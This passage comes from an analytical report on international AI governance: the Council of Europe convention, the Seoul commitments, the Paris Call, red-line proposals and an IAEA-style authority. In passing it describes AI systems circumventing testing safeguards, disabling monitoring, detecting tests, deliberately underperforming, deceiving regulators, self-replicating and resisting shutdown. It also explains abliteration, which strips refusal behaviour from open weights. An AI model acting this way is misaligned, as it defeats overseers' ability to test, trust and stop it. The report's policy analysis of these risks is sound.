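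UNESCO has since produced two assessment tools. The **Readiness Assessment Methodology** covers a whole country. Officials and experts answer questions about its laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, and the results help the government decide what to fix first. A ministry might find that the country has a data protection law but no regulator with enough staff to enforce it. The **Ethical Impact Assessment** covers a single AI system. UNESCO designed it mainly to help public bodies that buy AI work through its principles and ask suppliers difficult questions before signing a contract. Both tools are likely to be most useful to governments that cannot afford to develop their own.

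### Why rights need courts

The OECD's due diligence guidance lets a company decide how much risk to tolerate. A rights-based approach takes that decision away from the company, at least where the harm falls on someone else. A claimant whom software wrongly accuses of fraud loses the same money whether the error rate is 2% or 0.2%, and whether or not the supplier followed its own policy. A court would ask whether the authority had a lawful and proportionate reason to take her money. Judges have long experience with such questions and can answer them without settling how intelligent the software is.

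Courts also let the injured person act without waiting for anyone else. The claimant might learn from a published company report that the supplier tests its products for bias, but that will not get her benefits back. The information and complaint procedure that the convention requires could let her challenge the decision even if no regulator had looked into the detector. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that public interest organisations may sometimes complain as well, which matters when thousands of people have each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

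Governments can also misuse AI. The convention's preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. A code of conduct for frontier developers does little to stop police from misusing an ordinary AI system, and police are unlikely to report themselves. Independent courts are among the few institutions that can order a government to stop such misuse.

Courts usually act after harm has occurred, and they work best when there is an identifiable victim, a decision to challenge and a defendant within reach. The benefits case has all three, but a disinformation campaign that slightly misleads ten million voters may have none. The convention's risk management duties are therefore needed to address harms that lawsuits cannot.

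### The objection about companies

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly recalled in its opinion on the draft treaty that it had wanted private actors covered from the start. It regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by CAIDP, a civil society group. CAIDP's Karine Caunes said the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, those in the private sector. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiation documents and concludes that the level of protection fell during the talks.

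Defenders can reply that every party must address private risks, and only the means are optional. A government that relies on voluntary measures must declare this publicly and later report on its actions, so other parties can ask whether the measures work. The drafters also expected governments that do not apply the convention directly to companies to develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolves, though they did not say in which direction. A stricter text might also have attracted fewer signatures, and a treaty without the United States, Britain and Japan would reach fewer of the important AI companies.

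This reply is only partly convincing. A signature commits a state to little until it ratifies, and none of those three has ratified. The EU, the only party that has, already had an AI Act that applies to companies, so the treaty adds little to their obligations there. In a country that chooses voluntary measures, companies might face no demands beyond those already in the Hiroshima code. For now, the convention's main promise is protection against public authorities and their contractors.

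### The objection about frontier models

The convention does not mention model weights, CBRN weapons or capability thresholds. Its risk assessments depend on a system's context and intended use. This approach works for a benefits detector but much less well for a frontier model that millions of people use for purposes its developer never considered. The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore keep a dangerous model in its laboratory and argue that the convention does not apply.

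The best reply is that catastrophes also violate rights. People killed by an engineered pathogen lose their right to life, and a grave, widespread and permanent harm would rank very high on HUDERIA's factors even at a low probability. How governments should weigh such a harm against wrongful decisions that are happening now is a separate dispute. The research exemption would not cover a test in which a model broke into a hospital's computers, because that would interfere with people's rights. Even where the exemption applies, parties must exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research. The convention also allows for bans.

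A government could therefore use the convention to regulate frontier models, but it would still have to decide for itself which capabilities to test for, how well a developer must guard its model weights and when to stop a release. The drafters left room for supplementary treaties on specific issues, and one on frontier models could settle these points for the states that joined it. Amending the convention itself would be harder, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

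## The AI summits' case for testing frontier models

The Council of Europe left governments to decide which capabilities to test for and when to stop a release. The first AI summits were largely about these questions. At Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, governments pressed frontier model developers to look for dangerous abilities before release, and in Seoul 16 companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a limit. The summits in Paris and New Delhi then turned mainly to the benefits of AI. In November 2026 France returned to testing with the Paris Call, which has a firmer promise on shutting models down than the Seoul commitments but sets no limit on risk.

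### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is mostly a statement of concern. Its 28 signatory countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or unintended model behavior. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing, but did not say which tests a model should pass. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should take part in testing models before and after release.

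In Seoul six months later, companies made more specific promises. The 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. Each promised to do the following:

1. **Assess the risks.** The company examines a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers foreseeable misuse and how well its safeguards work, along with outside evaluations where appropriate.
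2. **Set thresholds.** It defines the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose that point and gives examples. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, who may include its home government.
3. **Reduce the risks.** It explains how it will keep them below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights.
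4. **Stop if that fails.** It continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve this, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. **Disclose.** It publishes how it carries out these steps and what part outsiders play, if any. It may withhold details that would increase the risk or give away too much commercial information, but it should share more with trusted parties such as its home government.

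The companies were to publish safety frameworks along these lines before the Paris summit of February 2025. They could change their approach as the science developed if they explained the changes publicly.

Suppose a developer fears that its new model could help people with no training make a pathogen. It cannot safely test this directly, so it gives 100 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Only 5 succeed with an ordinary search engine, and the developer decides that more than 15 would be intolerable. With the new model, 40 succeed. The developer then trains the model to refuse suspicious requests and monitors accounts for misuse, and in a second trial only 8 succeed. It can now offer the model through its own website and keep its promise. But it cannot publish the weights, because people with their own copies could remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring,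 bringing the number back to about 40. It also has to guard the weights well, since a thief could do the same.

The Seoul commitments therefore allow a company to release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards are good enough. They also let the company set the limit, which in this case is 15. A competitor could set its limit at 50, release the same model without any safeguards and still keep its promise. But the first developer would have had to publish its reasoning in advance, so it would be embarrassing to claim after the test that 45 was a reasonable limit.

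Governments meant to narrow this freedom. In a separate statement in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify shared thresholds for severe risk, covering model abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or evading human oversight. They wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit.

### How benefits took over the agenda

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. The hosts had changed the name from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", and the summit's statement made access to AI in poorer countries its first priority. The other priorities were trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The practical results included a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a planned network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

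The statement mentions safety mainly as one adjective among several. Signatories also called for a "global reflection" on safety, in a sentence quoted by ThePrint that also mentions gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson judged that the 799-word statement did almost nothing to make AI safer. She wanted governments to make the earlier voluntary commitments mandatory and to set capability levels that would trigger further audits.

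The Paris organisers had good reasons to widen the agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer, and a meeting about how to test other countries' models offers them little. More than twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley. But the organisers could have added new subjects without dropping the old one. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and participants presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. RUSI found that the summit also gave rather little attention to the harm AI was already doing, so people who cared more about that than about catastrophes gained little from the change. Investment received more attention. Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced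 a €200 billion fund for Europe.

The United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British government spokesperson as saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The British government agreed with much of the rest and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. It also told reporters that it would only join initiatives in the national interest, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill.

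The US government gave no official reason at the time. Its reason is usually inferred from Vice President JD Vance's warning at the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. Olson suspected that worry about China, which had signed, also played a part. If Vance's speech reflects the reason, France could not have satisfied both governments by changing the text, because tougher security provisions might have persuaded Britain to sign but would have given the United States more to object to.

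In February 2026 the series moved to New Delhi as the "AI Impact Summit". *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad*, an opinion piece published by TV BUS for the opening, presents the summits' successive names as a record of decline. It complains that the programme had a strand on "safe and trusted AI" but treated regulation as a brake on innovation and proposed no robust system of coordination. The piece campaigns for stricter rules and was written before the summit ended, so it is better evidence of the organisers' priorities than of what the summit achieved.

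### What the Paris Call promises

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that by the autumn of 2026, AI agents had tried to break into the computers of businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. This was the background to Macron's 9 November meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, which produced the Paris Call.

The signatories made three broad commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and the sharing of information. The promises within these vary greatly in strength, which is best judged by their verbs. A signatory can break its word if it "commits" to something, but hardly if it only "recognizes" the importance of something. The table is based on the full text at Government.nl.

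| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | All | To establish one | Firm, with no deadline |
| Public repository | All | To publish findings in a standard format and create a shared repository | Firm, except for sensitive findings |
| Safety standards | All | To ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Firm, where such standards exist |
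| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Firm |
| Third-party evaluation | Developers | To support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers | To build fail-safe mechanisms, including for training and internal use | Firm, for operations within their control |
| Open-weight models | Developers | To acknowledge the risk that people remove safeguards | No promise to act |
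| Internal governance | Developers | To work on a clear structure with independent oversight | A promise to work on it |
| Liability | Governments | To recognise the need for clear law on large-scale damage | No promise to act |
| Alerts | All | To share information and report incidents | Firm in principle, with the details left open |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure and confidential channels | Firm |

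The **common framework** is to cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and the risks of models that act more independently or pursue aims their developers did not intend. Signatories want it to build on existing work, including by the international network of government testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul summit. If developers publish their findings in one format, a health ministry in a country with no testing laboratory could compare two models before buying either. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that the **repository** would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own products. That depends on who decides which findings are sensitive, and the signatories did not settle this. Some findings should stay unpublished, such as a test that shows how to get a working nerve agent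 recipe out of a model, but a company might also be tempted to call a result sensitive because it is embarrassing.

Third-party evaluation comes up twice. In the passage on safety standards, all signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent" evaluation, without exception. In the passage on developers' own duties, the companies promise to support such evaluation where appropriate, in proportion to the risk, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that wants to keep outsiders away from a new model will cite the second passage and could argue that refusing access is its existing practice. The first passage is a better basis for a government that wants independent testing, but the government then needs a national standard for the developer to meet.

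The promise on shutdown is probably the most valuable in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, because it covers training and internal use, and a model can do damage before it has any customers. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes the leaders' statement in the Call that AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards". Research and testing are also where the Council of Europe's convention is weakest. However, the developers did not agree on when to use the shutdown mechanism or how often to check that it works. They also count "restrictions" and "pauses" as examples of the mechanism, so a company might claim to have kept the promise with a control that cuts an agent's internet access but leaves it running.

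The words "within their control" exclude other people's copies of **open-weight models**, models whose weights the developer has published. The Call mentions "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern inside a model associated with refusing requests and edits the weights to remove it. The developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. They did not promise to test whether a model is still safe after abliteration, which would be the obvious precaution before publishing its weights. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish open-weight models, which may explain why the Call raises the subject and why its wording is so mild.

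On **alerts**, the signatories only recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing news of serious ones quickly, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The incidents include cases in which people lose control of a system and warning signs that appear before any harm occurs. The Call does not specify whom an engineer should contact, or how soon, after finding that a model has tried to disable its monitoring.

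Governments promised confidential whistleblower channels so that employees and others with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks could report them without fear of legal or professional retaliation. These channels would give employees somewhere to go if their employer ignored them. Companies recognised that their internal governance should include reporting lines that protect their researchers, but they did not promise in return to release staff from confidentiality agreements.

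Some reports made the Call sound firmer than it is. ABC Color, for example, wrote that governments had committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, when they had only recognised the need to do so. The official texts also differ by one word. The French and Dutch governments' copies include "verification" among the results that signatories describe as urgent, but the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada does not. None of the three commitments sets up a way to verify anything, so the missing word matters little in practice.

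The larger omission is a risk threshold. The signatories list the Seoul commitments among the work they are building on, but do not repeat the promise to stop when a risk is too high. Of the ten companies that signed on 9 November, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had made that promise in Seoul. The other five have not agreed to any limit in either text.

### Who signed and when

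Ten companies and four civil society and research groups signed on 9 November alongside the first six states, according to the Prime Minister of Canada:

- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society and research groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

A day later, Government.nl also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories, and left out Sakana AI. Its list may have included every state whose leader took part in the meeting, whether or not the state had signed. Japan's government says it did not sign, and Stanciuc still counted six states and ten companies that evening. The number of signatory states had nearly tripled by 20 November, however.

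The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, although both companies had signed in Seoul. No EU official attended the meeting, according to Al Bayan, which is odd given that the EU already has binding rules for developers of frontier models.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that loss of control was a new security challenge that countries had to work on together, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). But she also said that there were various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight. Her chief cabinet secretary said the next day that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. Japan prefers to build on the Hiroshima process and plans to host an AI summit. Libnanews reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered help from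 Britain's AI Security Institute and wants to make AI a leading subject of the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

### Why test the most capable models first

The summits' approach concentrates on a small number of models. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a government that wants to prevent the most serious misuse can begin with perhaps a dozen developers and leave alone the thousands of firms that use AI for routine tasks such as sorting invoices. The costs fall mainly on companies that can afford the tests. If a model turns out to be harmless, testing will have delayed public access by only a few weeks.

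Testing also suits general-purpose models better than the Council of Europe's assessments of intended use do. A developer can find out whether its model can design a pathogen or break into a network, and so learn something about the worst a user could do with it, whatever the terms of service permit.

Dangers are also much easier to deal with when they are found early. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability before release can retrain the model, restrict it or keep it in the laboratory, but it loses these options once the weights are public. A threshold for acceptable risk is best chosen in advance, because by the time a model is ready, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it and may have a competitor about to release another.

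The value of this approach depends on the quality of the tests. A model that helps volunteers with a dangerous task provides strong evidence of a problem, but failure to help them is weaker evidence of safety, since the testers may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. Testing can itself be dangerous when the model is an agent that can act on other computers, so developers need secure test environments and a way to stop a model during an evaluation. Precautions should continue after a model passes, and the Call's provisions on shutdown and incident reports make most sense as a second line of defence at that stage.

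### Whether the Paris Call needs teeth

The French safety group CeSIA, which helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complains that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc also points out that it has no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." BetaKit doubts that the promises can have much effect without the United States and China.

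France can partly answer the complaint about enforcement. The signatories agreed to comply with safety standards under the supervision of national authorities, so a country that wants enforcement can write a standard, appoint a regulator and fine developers that ignore it. Macron's later proposal on market access would add a commercial penalty. The Call may also have attracted signatures because it was mild. Japan stayed out even though there were no penalties, and OpenAI and Microsoft might have stayed out of a stricter agreement.

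According to ABC Color, the French presidency also presents the Call as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. This seems overstated, since 16 companies had made commitments in Seoul two and a half years earlier. Unlike in Seoul, companies and governments signed the same text, which could help governments remind companies of what both agreed to.

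The lack of a limit is harder to defend, because enforcement cannot make up for it. A regulator that could impose large fines could punish a developer for having no shutdown mechanism or for hiding a known risk, but it could not use the Call to stop a developer that had disclosed an alarming test result, built the mechanism and decided to release the model anyway. Seven weeks earlier, Canada, Finland and Norway had supported a more ambitious idea in the Call for Control. Karadeglija reports that they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

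## The case for banned capabilities and an international authority

Under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own limit on risk, and the Paris Call contains no limit. Several groups of scientists and campaigners want governments to agree to ban certain AI actions and capabilities, and to create an international body that checks compliance. In September 2026, a group of governments asked UN members to explore creating such a body, but did not include the bans.

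### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are small meetings at which senior computer scientists and governance experts from China and the West draft joint statements. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The participants wanted governments to register models above certain capability levels and to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

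They had not yet said where the red lines should be. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they named five:

1. **Copying or improving itself.** No system should be able to do this without explicit human approval and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
2. **Seeking power.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Helping with weapons.** No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
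4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The other bans depend on the ban on deception, because a regulator who relies on tests cannot enforce them against a model that deliberately performs badly. The list also mixes bans on abilities with bans on tendencies. A model that can carry out a cyberattack breaks the rule on cyberattacks even if it has never tried, but it breaks the rule on seeking power only if it tries to gain power. Testers can look for an ability before release, but they may not discover a tendency until the model has had the opportunity to act on it.

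The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt with enforcement. Participants proposed that each state adopt a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and tripwires, which are warning signs that oblige a developer to act. An international body would bring the national safety authorities together. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to give its national authority a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model will not cross a red line. The participants also wanted new funding for verification research, so that one state could eventually check another's claims without learning its secrets. In Shanghai in July 2025, they repeated the request for verifiable red lines and pointed to growing evidence that models could deceive the people in charge of them.

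In these statements, leading scientists from the two rival AI powers agreed on fairly specific limits. They spoke only for themselves, so their agreement doesn't show that the two governments would agree.

### The red lines campaign

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to the UN in September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and put them into operation with robust enforcement. By mid-2026 the organisers counted more than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent individuals as signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The organisations include the Chinese developer Z.ai, so at least one frontier company has endorsed the call in its own name. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders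 Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* noted at the launch that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had not signed.

The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This has probably made it easier to sign. Some examples restrict what people do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or using it for mass surveillance. Others restrict the systems themselves, ruling out models that replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and models that nobody can immediately shut down if people lose control of them.

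Enforcement would work at three levels. A treaty would set common rules so that companies could not avoid them by moving to a laxer country. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body would develop audit methods and independently check that systems from any company or country complied.

The deadline is almost certain to pass without such an agreement. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call lists any prohibitions, and governments made no commitments at Bridgetown in late November. The organisers had suggested that the year could end with either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a ministerial statement by willing states that launched treaty talks. Either would only begin negotiations, whereas the original call was for governments to complete an agreement by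 the deadline.

The campaign reports six workshops in five countries over six months, and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six concerns came up at every workshop: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. The organisers see this as a sign of convergence, but it is rather weak evidence because they convened all the workshops and the attendees were presumably already interested in red lines. They also count Vice President Vance among the supporters of binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his warning in Paris against excessive regulation.

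### A wider coalition and the question of speed

A largely American coalition reached similar conclusions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). The institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, lists evangelical leaders, trade unions and progressive campaign groups among the backers. Signatories include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. By 23 November, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed.

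Most of the 33 principles concern subjects such as monopolies, children and liability. The main prohibition is on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. It would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. The signatories also reject designs that let a system replicate, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. For highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control, they want an independent review before development begins. Almost no other text requires a review this early.

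The coalition commissioned a web survey of 1,004 likely US voters, 69% of whom wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. That suggests a ban would not be unpopular in the US, the country that matters most. But the coalition chose the questions, and respondents may not have considered what they would give up for a ban.

Others in the industry have focused on the speed of development, which was the subject of *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter from AI company employees. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, reports that technology leaders including Amodei, Altman and Musk, who head Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for a slowdown that September. A slowdown gives testers and regulators time to catch up, but developers may still end up building the dangerous system. A ban can leave developers free to move as fast as they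 like until they reach a prohibited capability, and they may then have little time to notice that they have reached it.

### What reached governments

When Støre and Stubb launched the Call for Control on 21 September, Støre said he was responding to concerns that people from AI companies had expressed, according to A News. The leaders made three requests in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published.

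Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. This is firmer than the Paris Call, in which developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". But a company cannot make a test truly mandatory for itself, since it could drop the requirement the next day. A government would have to impose the test, and the leaders did not promise to do so or say what should happen if a model fails.

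Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A country without a testing laboratory would otherwise have to rely on claims from the developer or the developer's government.

**UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. States would only have to "explore" creating the institution, which might "enable" verification without doing any itself. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting but could not order a halt. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the leaders did not define the thresholds or set up a testing regime, and The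 Straits Times notes that they did not ask for a slowdown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day and has since proposed his own framework.

The table shows how much of the earlier proposals survived.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would check | What follows if a system crosses a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Five abilities or kinds of behaviour | National authorities, which an international body coordinates | Shutdown of every copy |
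| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Left to negotiation, with examples | National regulators and an international technical body | Severe penalties under national law |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Superintelligence for now, and certain designs | Independent overseers who can prohibit a system | Criminal penalties for executives if a prohibited child-targeted system or catastrophic harm results |
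| Call for Control | Nothing | Independent evaluators, and perhaps an international institution | A meeting of states |

The launch signatories came from every inhabited continent except South America. Twelve of the 20 countries were European, and the others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists Japan and India as absent, besides the United States, China, Britain and France. France had some sympathy with the initiative, since the Élysée text of the Paris Call names it among the efforts that laid the groundwork. Trump, by contrast, vowed two days before the launch not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

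Nine more countries soon signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. On 28 October, Støre and Stubb held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Experts from interested states are now to study possible international mechanisms and ways to make AI safer. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for reporting serious failures and near misses, as is done in aviation. This may be the easiest part to start, because a few willing countries can share reports without waiting for the United States or China.

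About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made more specific requests in a letter published on 13 October about models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. Four days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control less than three weeks before that. The two positions are compatible if the Commission thinks the EU is well protected and the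 rest of the world isn't, but a rogue system could attack European computers from a server outside the EU.

### Why some risks may need a ban

Most safety rules improve through accidents. After a crash, investigators and engineers find the fault, and regulators change the rules. Society accepts some accidents because it survives them and can correct its mistakes. This approach fails for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has copied itself beyond anyone's reach, because the first failure could kill millions of people or make it impossible to regain control. Rules to prevent such harms therefore have to come before there is conclusive evidence that the harms will happen.

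Liability law does not fill this gap. Suppose a company worth €500 billion can earn €10 billion from a capability that has a 1% chance of causing €5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €50 billion, five times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only €5 billion, and it still expects to profit from releasing the model. Even perfect courts could not change this, because they cannot collect €5 trillion from a bankrupt company.

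Even if the company's managers want to hold back, a rival may release a similar model. The company would then give up €10 billion while the public faced nearly the same danger as before. The managers may even conclude that the world is safer with their model in the lead because they are more careful than the rival, but the rival's managers can reason the same way. A national law would solve the problem if all the rivals were in one country. If they are in different countries, each government has to fear that its restraint will give another an economic or military advantage. Each might accept a limit if the others did, but only if it could check that they were complying. This is the main argument for a common ban with international verification.

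The argument is strongest for a short list of extreme harms. It does not support a ban on AI that gives bad legal advice, since people can notice bad advice and get it corrected. It also depends on the chance of catastrophe being large enough. If the true chance in the example were 0.01%, the expected damage would be €500 million and a ban would cost far more than it saved. Critics who doubt the danger therefore have a reason to reject the ban even if they accept the rest of the argument.

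### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Støre has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The red lines campaign also suggests the IAEA as a model for a technical verification body. The comparison is useful, but it fits some parts of the problem much better than others.

#### What can be counted

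The IAEA counts uranium and plutonium. Its inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15, it should have 105 left. If the inspectors find 97, 8 kilograms are missing and someone has to explain why. Measurement errors complicate the sum, but the principle is simple because material that leaves a plant is no longer there.

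Model weights are different because a thief can copy them and leave the original intact, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The specialised chips used to train large models are more like plutonium. A few companies make them, they are expensive, and a frontier developer needs a great many. An inspector could compare sales records with the chips in a data centre. But unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which is set by physics, the number of chips needed to reach a given capability falls as training methods improve. A limit that covers every dangerous training run today may miss some in three years, so the authority would have to keep lowering it and inspect more and more ordinary businesses.

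#### What can be inspected

The IAEA puts seals and cameras in declared nuclear plants and takes samples. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and inspectors could confirm that it exists and count its chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or a translation model. Inspectors would need access to records or to the model itself, which companies regard as trade secrets and governments may regard as military secrets. Researchers are working on technical verification methods that would reveal less.

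Testing a model is also less conclusive than testing nuclear material. A uranium sample has the same enrichment whoever tests it, but a model that fails to design a pathogen in one test may succeed days later, once someone connects it to new tools.

The IAEA's record also shows the limits of inspecting only declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared facilities. States later agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors broader access, but each country decides whether to accept it. An AI agency that inspected only the data centres on a government's list would likewise miss any that the government left off.

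#### Who would consent

The IAEA began work in 1957, but most states had no general duty to accept its inspections until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept their weapons, as did France and China when they joined much later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

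Most of the countries that consented were therefore giving up something they did not yet have. For frontier AI, the most important countries to get consent from are the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. An agency that inspected every country except these two would miss most of the problem. It might still check data centres in the Gulf or Europe, and could offer poorer countries access to AI in return for cooperation, as the IAEA does with nuclear medicine and power.

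The comparison is most convincing for very large training runs, because inspectors can find a building full of chips. It is least convincing for finished models, because no agency can recall weights once strangers have copied them. An international authority would therefore have to act before or during training to be of much use. The Call for Control asks for tests before release, which may be too late if a model can escape from the laboratory or be stolen.

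### Three objections

The examples of red lines are often vaguer than they look. Nearly all software companies now use AI to write code, and when an AI developer does this, its model helps build the next one. Whether this counts as a system "improving itself without authorisation" depends on how closely a person must follow the work for it to count as human control. One cyber example from the red lines campaign covers models that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A model that finds and exploits 50 flaws a week would cross this line if layoffs cut the number that software makers fix each week from 60 to 40, even if the model itself stayed the same.

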